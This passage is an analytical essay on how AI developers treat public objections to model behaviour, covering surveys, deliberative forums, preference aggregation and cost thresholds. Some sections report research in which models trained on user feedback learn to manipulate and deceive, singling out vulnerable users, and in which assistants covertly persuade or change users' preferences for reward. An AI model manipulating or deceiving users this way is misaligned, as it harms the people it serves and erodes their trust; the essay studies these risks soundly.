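After OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, some users could choose between it and its replacement. When announcing GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. There are several possible explanations for this low figure, including that the objection faded with time.

Only subscribers could choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty subscribes, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the choice. GPT-4o was also no longer the default, so inertia now favoured its replacement. People who selected GPT-4o didn't always get it. Wu notes that the head of ChatGPT confirmed in late September 2025 that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Many protesters valued GPT-4o most in those conversations.

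The replacement had changed too. OpenAI says users' feedback about GPT-4o's warmth and creativity shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A person who rejected GPT-5 in August and accepted GPT-5.2 in January may never have changed her mind about GPT-5. Naito studied only the first 48 hours for a similar reason. OpenAI kept altering GPT-5 without public notice, so a comparison over several weeks would have mixed changes in people's attitudes with changes in the model.

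For a committed minority, the objection didn't fade. Wu found that posting peaked around the final retirement in February 2026, six months after the first withdrawal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users were protesting partly because they found the newer model cold. By then GPT-5 and its successors were no longer new, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for these complaints, but attachment to GPT-4o is still a good one.

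OpenAI could have learned more by switching users to GPT-5 at randomly chosen times and keeping a holdout group on an unaltered GPT-4o. After three months, it could have let everyone choose between the two models. Comparing the choices of people who had switched recently with those of people who had used GPT-5 from the start would have shown how much of the early dislike wears off.

### Whether people who know more object less

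Developers often hope that explaining AI will make people more willing to use it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), 64% of 301 online respondents said that people who know more about AI want to use it more. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

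Tully and colleagues found the opposite in seven studies, where people who knew less about AI were typically more receptive to it. Most of the studies tested knowledge with factual questions instead of asking people how much they thought they knew. Students with less knowledge, for example, were more inclined to use AI for their assignments. A comparison of 27 countries showed a similar pattern.

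The researchers think this happens because AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. If a program can predict which jokes people will find funny, someone who knows little about AI may think it has a sense of humour and feel awe, while someone who knows more may see a system matching patterns. When the researchers described tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, people who knew more about AI were more receptive instead.

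Fear doesn't explain the result. People who knew more about AI generally thought it was more capable and more ethical, and feared it less, yet they were still less keen to use it. A developer who explains how a system works might therefore correct some people's fears and still make them less keen to use it. That wouldn't mean the explanation had failed. If someone accepted an AI counsellor because she thought it felt sympathy for her, her acceptance was based on a misunderstanding, like the approvals from raters who misread a request.

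Tully and colleagues measured what people already knew about AI, so the studies don't establish that teaching people about it makes them less receptive. People who know more may differ in other ways, although in one study the link between AI knowledge and lower receptivity remained after the researchers controlled for general knowledge and readiness to use technology. A direct test would teach a randomly chosen group how a system works and compare their views with those of people who had not yet had the lesson.

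AI experts are more optimistic about AI than the public, but their knowledge may not be the reason. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that 84% of experts expect AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of American adults. For school education, the figures are 61% and 24%. Experts chose to work on AI, and many earn their living from it, which could explain their optimism. Expecting AI to benefit society is also different from wanting to use it for a particular task.

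### Rising use and worsening opinions

Americans have become more negative about AI as it has become more common. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random. In one of them, conducted by the Pew Research Center in June 2026, 52% said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% said they were more excited than concerned. The ratio of concerned to excited people rose from about two to one in 2021, when Pew first asked, to more than five to one in 2026. Pew described AI slightly differently in 2021, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change.

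In the title of its March 2026 poll, Quinnipiac University reported that Americans' use of AI was increasing while their views of it soured. In that poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. Six months later, Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found almost the same split, 53% to 34%.

These figures don't fit the idea that people oppose AI mainly because it is new to them. But they don't show that using AI makes people dislike it either. Suppose bad news about AI makes everyone more negative while more people start to use it:

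| | Share who use AI | Negative among users | Negative among non-users | Negative overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier survey | 20% | 30% | 60% | 54% |
| Later survey | 60% | 50% | 80% | 62% |

Use of AI and negative views of it have both risen, although users are less negative than non-users in both surveys. Using AI could still have made people more positive than they would otherwise have been. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people as they start using AI or, better, give a randomly chosen group access before the others.

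Some concerns in the Quinnipiac poll also have little to do with whether people are used to the technology. In September, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted the companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. A person can use a chatbot every day, find it helpful and still hold both views.

### Organised deliberation

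Discussion may change people's minds when using the AI on their own does not, because it exposes them to arguments they hadn't considered. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public, give the participants briefing materials and have them discuss the subject in small groups. Participants can usually question experts before they answer the same survey again. The change between the two surveys is meant to show how people's views would shift if they had time and good information.

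Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several forums on AI. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes one on generative AI, run with Meta and the Behavioral Insights Team, that involved 1,545 people. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* by Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) also covers participants' existing attitudes to technology and their use of AI chatbots. Such questions help test the familiarity explanation. If it is right, discussion should change the views of people who have never used a chatbot more than those of regular users.

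In November 2025, the lab held a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, it involved 503 people from India and the United States, and Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft also took part. A month earlier, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado came together to consider proposals from Colorado's law on automated decisions, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

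The Colorado exercise also had control groups, which matter because opinions can shift between two surveys without any discussion. As with A/B tests, subtracting the control group's change from the participants' change gives the forum's effect. If support rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 40% to 45% in the control group, the forum accounts for 10 points of the rise. The samples are small for this purpose. With 52 people, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

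A control group can't show which part of the forum changed people's minds. It could have been the facts, other participants' arguments, a confident speaker, or a wish to please the hosts. So it matters who wrote and approved the briefing. A company that wants to sell AI agents could provide one that contains only true statements but omits the best objection. To check for this, the organisers could randomly give some groups a briefing by the company and others one by its critics. If both sets of groups reached similar conclusions, those conclusions probably wouldn't depend on who wrote the briefing.

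The questions can also limit the answers. The two guiding questions Meta lists for the forum on AI agents are how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither is about whether companies should build them at all. Someone who thinks they shouldn't could still discuss which uses are least bad, and the results might then make her look like a supporter. The Colorado deliberation, by contrast, was about how the law should restrict automated decisions, so a sceptical participant had an obvious way to express her view.

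Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* introduces the project by describing a significant gap between the technology companies are developing and the public's understanding of it. That gap may well exist, but organisers who start from it may be quick to treat a change towards acceptance as learning and a change towards refusal as a misunderstanding. Malkin and Alnemr's paper *Big Tech-Driven Deliberative Projects*, summarised by The Living Library, examines who commissions such projects and what participants can decide.

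Organisers can also leave out people's conditions when they summarise the results. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* says a recurring theme in two forums was that people are open to various uses of chatbots as long as they are properly informed. Someone who accepts a chatbot on that condition still objects to one that hides what it is doing. A developer who records only that she became more accepting omits the condition, which should affect the design.

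### When people accept what they can't change

Even if a trial or forum is well run and most people end up accepting the new behaviour, that doesn't prove they were biased when they refused it, because people adapt to what they can't change. The philosopher Jon Elster calls the result an adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes because wanting them is frustrating, though he doesn't notice that this is the reason and has learned nothing new about them.

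Elster distinguishes this from deliberately changing one's wishes, as Dorsey's failed dancer did when she trained herself to prefer painting. He also distinguishes it from learning. Someone who tries city life and finds she likes it should still like it when she is free to move back to the country. If she prefers the city only while she has to live there, her preference probably came from having no alternative.

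Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes a woman who carried bricks at an Indian kiln for years, earned less than the men and did not complain, since she saw no prospect of anything else. Nussbaum argues that people's satisfaction is a poor measure of how justly a society treats them, because people with few options may have learned to expect little. She doesn't think adapting to limits is always bad, since a child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird is probably better off.

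Either explanation could apply to someone who demanded the return of GPT-4o in August 2025 and said a year later that the newer models were fine. She may have discovered that they met her needs, or she may have stopped thinking about a model she couldn't have. Asking how satisfied she is won't show which happened, because she would give the same answer in both cases.

A developer can distinguish learning from resignation by letting people return to the old version. Most people who have learned that the new version is better should stay with it, while many who were only resigned to it should go back. The developer has to offer the real old version, with the person's settings and past conversations intact, at no extra charge. The return of GPT-4o did not meet these conditions because many users had to pay for it and ChatGPT sometimes switched others to another model.

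Staying can also be a habit, because after a few months the new version has become the status quo. To allow for this, the developer can give half the users the old version for a month and then the new one for a month, and give the other half the reverse order. Everyone has then used both and can choose freely. Suppose 60% of those who finished on the new version choose to keep it, and 50% of those who finished on the old version choose the new one. The earlier calculation with v and b gives a preference of 0.20 for the new version and a pull of 0.20 towards whichever version people used last. Without that pull, about 55% would choose the new version.

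The developer can also vary whether people can return to the old version while they get used to the new one. One randomly chosen group uses the new version for three months and cannot switch back, while another can switch back at any time. If average satisfaction rises from 4 to 6 in the first group but from 4 to 5 in the second, about half of the first group's rise may be resignation. This calculation must include ratings of the new version from people in the second group who switched back, or the survivorship problem will distort it.

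None of these designs works for people who never chose the system. A loan applicant can't return to the bank's old procedure. If she has stopped objecting to an automated decision, she may have concluded that nobody was listening. The bank could offer a randomly chosen group of applicants a free review by an employee, with no delay and no effect on their chances. If most of the people who said they accepted the automated decision ask for the review, their survey answers were a poor guide to what they wanted.

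## Acting on an objection without overriding dissent

Once a developer decides that some rejections are only status-quo bias, it has several ways to stop them from affecting the model. Most look like routine data cleaning, and all can remove informed objections too. Suppose 100 people judge an AI system that would allocate emergency housing, and 31 reject it. Twelve of the 100 have applied for such housing, and nine of those twelve reject the system because its form has no place for facts such as a violent former partner living nearby.

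### How refusals disappear from the data

The developer might first drop raters who often disagree with the others, assuming they are careless. If that removes the nine applicants, the overall refusal rate falls only from 31% to 24%, but the rate among applicants falls from 75% to zero. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or giving less weight to answers from people who have no view, whom they identify by inconsistency rather than by disagreement with others. They also warn that filtering out the items raters disagree about removes genuinely complex cases.

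A developer that includes everyone can still lose the refusals if it records only the majority's answer. Trained on all 100 votes, the reward model would learn a gap of ln(69/31), or 0.80, in favour of the system. With one majority label per item, a vote of 69 to 31 looks the same as a vote of 99 to 1. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that training on paid annotators' comparisons resolves their disagreements "only implicitly". As a result, nobody has to decide that the applicants should lose or explain why.

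Summaries of people's reasons can have the same effect. For *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people what a good answer to contested questions should do or avoid. The full version of the dataset keeps about 15 criteria per question, including contradictory ones, while the core version keeps at most four that are popular and compatible. One question came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women. Participants on average favoured a clear moral objection to discrimination, but also a neutral tone that didn't scold. The core version contains neither criterion, so somebody who read only that version wouldn't know about the tension. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives.

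A test of accuracy may not reveal what a summary has left out, because a summary can predict the crowd's average well without containing anything that only a minority wanted. In ranking new answers, scores from the full version agreed with the crowd's combined ranking on 75% of pairs, and scores from the core version agreed on 76%.

Estimating a bias and subtracting it is more precise, but the developer has to be right that the whole estimate is bias. In the example where 40% chose an assistant's new behaviour, correcting for a pull of 0.71 towards the current one turned a gap of 0.41 against the new behaviour into a gap of 0.30 in its favour. Suppose half of that pull came from something reasonable, such as the work of relearning when to rely on the assistant. Correcting for only the other half would leave a gap of about 0.06 against the new behaviour. The share choosing it would then be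 49% instead of 57%, so whether it had a majority would depend on how the developer classified half of the pull.

Correcting for the average bias also affects people who never had it. The housing applicants may feel no attachment to human caseworkers, yet the developer would discount their refusals as much as everyone else's. Stanford's course slides describe a similar problem with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people compare two options the same way regardless of the other options available. An overworked reviewer who becomes less tolerant of mediocre papers violates that assumption, and the model treats her changing standards as noise.

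The developer can also get fewer refusals by asking different people. In a late-2025 survey of 51,993 Americans (Anthropic, 2026), 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. The 6% who used AI daily both at work and at home worried less about every harm the survey listed and were less inclined to slow AI down. A company that surveyed only its heaviest users would hear fewer objections without changing anybody's mind. The choice of sample wouldn't change every result, since 74% of these heavy users and 71% of the public wanted the government involved in AI.

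Even if a developer doesn't choose a sample, it can end up learning mostly from its heaviest users, as with the professor and the junior researcher who reviewed conference papers. In an illustrative model in Stanford's slides, one group's 10% advantage in the quality of help it receives grows to 40% after 15 rounds.

### Training that rewards changing people's minds

The data may also stay intact while the people change. The developer needn't intend this, because ordinary training can reward a system for influencing the people who judge it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that most training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. In their model, the system's actions can change a person's state of mind, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, R_θ,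 so she may judge the same action differently before and after the change.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, and his present self would score the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, then showing him conspiracy theories for H steps gives a total of:

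−100 + 100 × (H − 1)

The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third. A system trained to maximise Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him whenever it has at least three steps. The same incentive could apply to the shop assistant that interrupts its users. The assistant could earn better ratings by asking more useful questions, or by persuading the owner that careful people enjoy interruptions.

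The obvious remedy is to choose which of Bob's judgements should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do this, and six of them show why the choice is difficult.

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The system may hold her to views she would have outgrown |
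| The person as she would have become without the system | The system can't help her improve on that |
| One "correct" version of her, such as one without biases | Somebody has to decide which version is correct |
| Every version she might become | Often the only acceptable action is to do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the second row because raters judge a response after it has affected them. A developer who subtracts an estimated bias is using the fifth row. Making the system plan only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either, because some influence, such as clickbait, is rewarded immediately.

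The mathematics alone also can't show which influence is wrong. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano lessons, which a child hates at first and later loves, the same numbers would describe good teaching. Carroll and colleagues accept that changing people can be the purpose of a system, as with tutoring or therapy. They conclude that every objective they examined either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

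Experiments with simulated users suggest that training a model to win users' approval can teach it to manipulate them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on simulated feedback such as a thumbs up, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who tested such a model on typical users would probably find nothing wrong, although vulnerable users may be harder to identify in real life than in a simulation.

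### How well AI persuades

Developers could also persuade people deliberately, by having a chatbot answer objections until users accept a system. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. If a chatbot converted opponents of an AI system at that rate, and nobody moved the other way, opposition would fall from 70% to about 36%.

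Some of those conversions may be good, since people ought to change their minds when they learn something. But the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Readers can't check claims that arrive so fast, and the claims may be wrong. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of 76,977 people in the UK, found that the most persuasive models tended to be the least accurate. Training techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

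Researchers had set up these conversations to persuade people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in ordinary use. They gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose assistant and, after four weeks, randomly switched some to a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. This version raised its arguments only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. After eight weeks, views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36, about ten times as much.

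The covert version had few opportunities to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, 40% of the people assigned to this version never saw the subject mentioned. If it had no effect on them, it moved the rest by about 0.057 standard deviations, which is still small. This is reassuring about political views that seldom come up, but less so about an assistant's own behaviour, because every complaint a user makes to the assistant gives it a natural opportunity to respond.

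Telling people they are talking to an AI doesn't protect them from being persuaded by it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a persuasive chatbot. It moved their views by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. The label probably made little difference because nearly everyone already knew the chatbot was an AI. When a third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points. A developer who wants to answer users' objections through a chatbot should therefore disclose that purpose, because agreement from people who know the purpose is better evidence than agreement that depends on hiding it.

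Even people who sincerely agree to an AI system may not use it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that the conversations that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that changed behaviour most. Someone who tells a chatbot that she now accepts automated housing decisions may still ask for a caseworker.

### Whether a "true preference" exists

Correcting for a bias assumes that the person has an unbiased preference underneath. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), the economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise this assumption in behavioural economics. They argue that economists imagine a rational agent with consistent preferences inside each person, and try to recover those preferences by removing the psychological errors that distort how they are expressed. But psychology, they argue, gives no reason to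 believe that such an agent exists.

Their discussion uses the familiar example of a cafeteria customer who takes whichever dessert the staff display most prominently. She may simply feel more like eating cake when she sees it first, and more like eating fruit when she sees that first. Perfect reasoning wouldn't tell her which feeling to trust, because neither involves an error of reasoning. Calling her choice of cake a mistake would imply that she really wanted fruit, or that the display overrode some fixed preference.

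If the critics are right, the v in the formula v − b is a prediction of what people would choose if neither option were current, not a hidden wish. People's feelings in that situation could also depend on how the options are presented. The prediction is still useful, but a developer needs a separate argument for acting on it instead of on what people chose. The criticism doesn't apply to factual misunderstandings. A rater who wrongly thinks the housing system evicts people would presumably want someone to tell her.

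People who seem ignorant may know something the experts don't. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after rain brought radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Government scientists first expected restrictions on selling sheep to last about three weeks, but on some farms they lasted for years. The scientists had relied on what they knew about clay soils, which bind caesium, whereas the acid, peaty hill soil left it available to plants. They also tested a treatment on sheep in fenced plots, although farmers warned them that hill sheep don't thrive when penned.

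An official who blamed the farmers' scepticism on ignorance of radiation would have missed what they knew about sheep and soil. The farmers weren't right about everything, and distrust alone doesn't make an objection correct. Similarly, the nine housing applicants may know more than the developer about what happens when a form leaves out a dangerous neighbour, even though they know less about machine learning.

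Prejudice can also make a listener give a speaker less credibility than she deserves, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). In one of her examples, from the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge correctly suspects Ripley of murdering her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition. Fricker also describes people who struggle to explain a wrong because their society has no concept for it yet, as with sexual harassment before it had a name. This is another reason to keep a refusal that comes with a poor explanation.

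A developer can test its reviewers for the first kind of injustice. It can give them the same written objection with different descriptions of the author, such as a housing applicant or a professor of social policy, and compare how often they call it bias.

### Why deferring isn't neutral

These arguments justify caution, but they don't require a developer to follow every recorded preference. Training on the votes as they stand isn't neutral either, because it gives habits the same weight as reasons. For example, deferring to bank staff who were used to an unfair loan system would harm the rejected applicants because of the staff's habit. It may also entrench that habit, because if a model learns today's preferences and then shapes what people encounter, they may express the same preferences when the developer next asks.

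Stanford's slides use the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between preferences about one's own life and "nosy" preferences about other people's. A person who wants a human to decide her own application has a stronger claim than one who wants humans to decide everybody's. The slides allow overriding preferences that harm third parties, that were formed under poor conditions such as exhaustion, or that collectively harm everyone. The second ground is easy to abuse because a developer could attribute almost any objection to poor conditions. The slides also warn that the standards used to override people may be those of the dominant group.

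The bigger practical problem is that developers rarely question approvals in the same way. A refusal may delay a launch, so somebody investigates it, whereas an approval that came from flattery or novelty causes no trouble. As with the comprehension check, testing only the refusals shifts the result towards approval, and each further test shifts it more. If 60 people refuse and 40 approve, three tests that each remove a fifth of the remaining refusals would leave about 31 refusals against 40 untested approvals, and the majority against the system would become a minority.

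A developer could easily apply this sort of one-sided scrutiny to Anthropic's survey, in which nearly half of respondents wanted no AI involvement in their own work, even on the tasks they thought AI did best. A person who fears for her job has good reason to keep AI away from tasks it does well, though a developer might call that status-quo bias. People were also more willing to use AI for tasks they thought it did better, which suggests that many of them were judging performance. A fair investigator would also ask whether the people who welcomed AI had overestimated it.

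The developer could use Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's method to test approvals, by telling a randomly chosen half of the raters what it had trained or instructed the assistant to do, such as agreeing with users to keep them chatting. If approval is much lower in that half than in the other, some of the approval depended on people not knowing this.

### Comparing the cost of each mistake

A developer will seldom be certain that an objection is mere bias, so it has to decide how sure is sure enough. Let p be the probability that nothing except bias supports the objection. If the developer dismisses the objection, it risks overruling a sound one, at a cost of C1. If it defers, it risks giving way to mere bias, at a cost of C2. The expected costs are:

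dismissing: (1 − p) × C1

deferring: p × C2

Dismissing an objection has the lower expected harm only when p, the probability that dismissing it is right, is greater than C1/(C1 + C2), where C1 is the harm of wrongly dismissing it and C2 is the harm of wrongly deferring to it. As an illustration, if wrongly dismissing an objection is nine times as bad as wrongly deferring to it, the developer needs to be more than 90% sure that dismissing it is right.

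| Proposal | C1 to C2 | Dismiss only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A shorter greeting from a chat assistant | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| An assistant that asks before sending the shop's email | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| An AI that allocates emergency housing | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| The same AI, with no way to reverse its decisions | 99 to 1 | 99% |

A biased person can still be right, so evidence that novelty influenced her doesn't by itself make p high. The developer also has to check whether anything else supports her objection.

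Wrongly deferring to an objection can do more harm than wrongly dismissing it. If the AI would find homes for many families whom caseworkers overlook, C2 is large and the bar should fall. The developer can also change the proposal so that mistakes do less harm, rather than just accept or dismiss the objection. If any applicant can choose a caseworker instead, C1 might fall from 9 to 1, which would lower the bar from 90% to 50%. That works only if applicants can freely make that choice. If asking for a caseworker adds six weeks to the wait, most of the original harm remains.

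The rule's weakness is that somebody has to choose the numbers. A developer can lower the threshold to 75% by setting C1 at 3 instead of 9, and it has an interest in doing so. The costs also fall on different people, since wrongly dismissing an objection hurts applicants, while much of the cost of deferring may fall on the developer. Adding these costs together assumes that a gain to one can make up for a loss to the other. Someone who believes that people have a right to a human decision would reject that assumption and wouldn't accept any figure for C1. An estimate of p can't answer that objection, so the developer needs to address the moral argument itself.

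### Safeguards

The simplest way to guard against biased numbers is to set them before anyone sees the votes. The developer writes down the costs, the tests it will run and the results that would make it keep or discount an answer, and it commits to running the same tests on approvals. Without this commitment, it could keep testing the refusals until they fail. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr similarly decided in advance that an effect of less than 3.7 points either way would count as practically none.

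The developer should also report results separately for the people the system affects. In the housing example, 31% are against overall, compared with 75% of applicants. With only twelve applicants, that 75% has a margin of error of about 25 points, so the developer should recruit more of them instead of treating the result as too uncertain to use. Stanford's slides suggest setting a minimum standard for every group, so that a good average can't hide a bad result for one of them.

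Publishing the minority's views, as the full version of the *CoVal* data does, lets outsiders check what a summary left out. Developers can also give minorities a share in the result. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* recommends methods from multi-winner voting for choosing the principles in a model's constitution, the written document that guides its training. Suppose 70 of 100 participants support one list of ten principles and 30 support another. Taking the ten most popular principles gives the majority all ten, whereas a proportional method gives the minority about three. The developer would still have to settle conflicts between the two sets, but would have to do so openly.

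Participants should see the final text, because someone may have misread their views while producing it. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) generates constitutions from people's reasons and values, but treats them only as candidates that developers should check with the people concerned. It also found that people preferred these constitutions when they compared whole documents, which is a reason to ask about the complete text as well as the separate principles.

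People need some way to respond when a developer overrules them. Stanford's slides recommend explaining each override, documenting the harm that justifies it and allowing appeals. An opt-out goes further because it lets people act on an objection without first proving that it is sound. But opting out does little for someone who thinks no machine should allocate housing to anyone.

Finally, someone other than the developer should decide which objections count as bias. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts. An outside panel would need access to the raw answers and the power to delay a launch, and it should include people from the affected group. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that state-backed AI projects repeatedly draft, test and revise their constitutions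 to reflect diverse perspectives, and argues that a democratic state gives such a document legitimacy that commercial AI lacks. But a state isn't always neutral, because a government department that wants to use the housing system to save money has the same interest as a company in finding that the objections are bias.

### What developers have done with public input

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of how it handled such objections. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to contested questions and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and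 conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker support for the rules than it seems. The model that applied them had already been trained on human preference data, which OpenAI says probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. It might have agreed with people fairly often whatever the rules said. OpenAI also chose the questions, and participants had to be able to read English.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers accepted some, postponed others and rejected others. OpenAI acknowledges that it never checked the final proposals with the participants. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a technology vendor, one accepted change clarified that the models may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular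 people, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed it. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper, reported in September that the feature still had no launch date after repeated delays.

OpenAI had a good reason to reject tailored political content. Participants judged single answers and had no reason to consider how millions of targeted messages might affect other people, and the research on persuasion supports that concern. But OpenAI could have explained the risk to the participants and asked them again. If most had then agreed, OpenAI would have had their informed support, and if they hadn't, it would have learned that the disagreement was about values.

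In both cases the public wanted to allow something that OpenAI held back. This is unusual evidence of a developer questioning what the public approves, but it doesn't show how OpenAI would respond if most participants rejected a product it wanted to sell. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

Anthropic has also experimented with public input. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, describes a project in which members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a constitution. A model trained on those principles showed less social bias than one trained on a standard constitution, but the survey concludes that developers don't seem to have meaningfully adopted such methods. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026, credits company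 staff, several Claude models and external reviewers. The credits don't mention a public vote or panel, though public opinion may have reached the writers in other ways.

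## Combining the tests in one worked case

Suppose a developer wants its assistant to tell users when it thinks their plan is mistaken, and then do the task as they asked. Similarly, Askell and colleagues want Anthropic's Claude to voice its concerns when it disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, and then try to fix it the user's way. They also list excessive warnings and needless check-ins among the faults of an overcautious assistant. The survey below and all its numbers are invented.

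### One survey, two comparisons

The developer surveys 1,000 people who have passed a comprehension check showing they know the assistant would still carry out the task. It randomly assigns them to four groups of 250. Two groups read that the behaviour is new, and two read that the assistant already behaves this way. Within each pair, one group also reads that independent tests have proved that the warnings prevent serious mistakes. Before answering, people must say whether the behaviour was described as new or current, because the label can't affect anyone who missed it. Xiao and colleagues used a similar check in their replication.

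| Number who reject the behaviour | No benefit mentioned | Benefit mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called new | 165 of 250 (66%) | 135 of 250 (54%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Called current | 135 of 250 (54%) | 105 of 250 (42%) | 240 of 500 (48%) |

Calling the behaviour new instead of current raises rejection from 48% to 60%. The 95% interval for this 12-point difference runs from about 6 to 18 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Mentioning the benefit lowers rejection from 60% to 48%. So some people seem to favour whatever is in place, and some seem to have a performance objection that evidence can answer.

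The label makes a 12-point difference whether or not people read about the benefit, but the survey is too small to show whether evidence weakens the pull of the status quo. The margin of error on the comparison between the two label effects is about 12 points either way. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains the problem in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). The difference between two groups' effects has twice the standard error of the average effect, so detecting a difference half as large as that average takes 16 times as many people. The developer would need 16,000 people to detect a 6-point difference as reliably as it detected the 12-point label effect.

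As in the earlier label tests, people may also take the word "current" as a sign of quality. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) similarly point out in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* that calling an imaginary country a democracy also changes where people think it is. The developer can check for this by asking everyone how carefully they think the company tested the behaviour before anyone used it. If people who read "current" give higher answers, part of the 12 points may come from a sensible inference.

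In Dafoe and colleagues' experiments, asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract didn't solve this problem. Specifying a detail, such as how much testing took place, helped only with that detail and closely related ones. Describing a situation in which chance decided the matter tended to help with all the details. The developer could therefore say that a lottery decided which users already have the behaviour.

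### How many people the label affects

The developer can't conclude that 12% of people are biased. Imagine that 100 people could answer under each label without remembering their first answer. The survey's results are compatible with either of these extremes, and with anything in between:

| Out of 100 people | Fewest affected | Most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Reject it only when it is called new | 12 | 52 |
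| Reject it only when it is called current | 0 | 40 |
| Reject it under both labels | 48 | 8 |
| Accept it under both labels | 40 | 0 |

In both columns, 60 people reject the behaviour when it is new and 48 when it is current. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula. If N is the share who reject the behaviour when it is called new, and C the share who reject it when it is called current, then:

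max(0, N − C) ≤ share who reject it only when it is called new ≤ min(N, 1 − C)

With N at 0.60 and C at 0.48, the share is between 12% and 52%. It is exactly 12% only if nobody rejects the behaviour for being current. That assumption is plausible but not certain, since someone who thinks today's assistants are badly designed might distrust a behaviour because those assistants already have it. If the assumption holds, the label accounts for a fifth of the rejections in the "new" groups, or 60 out of 300. The survey doesn't show which 60, so the developer has no basis for removing anyone's answer.

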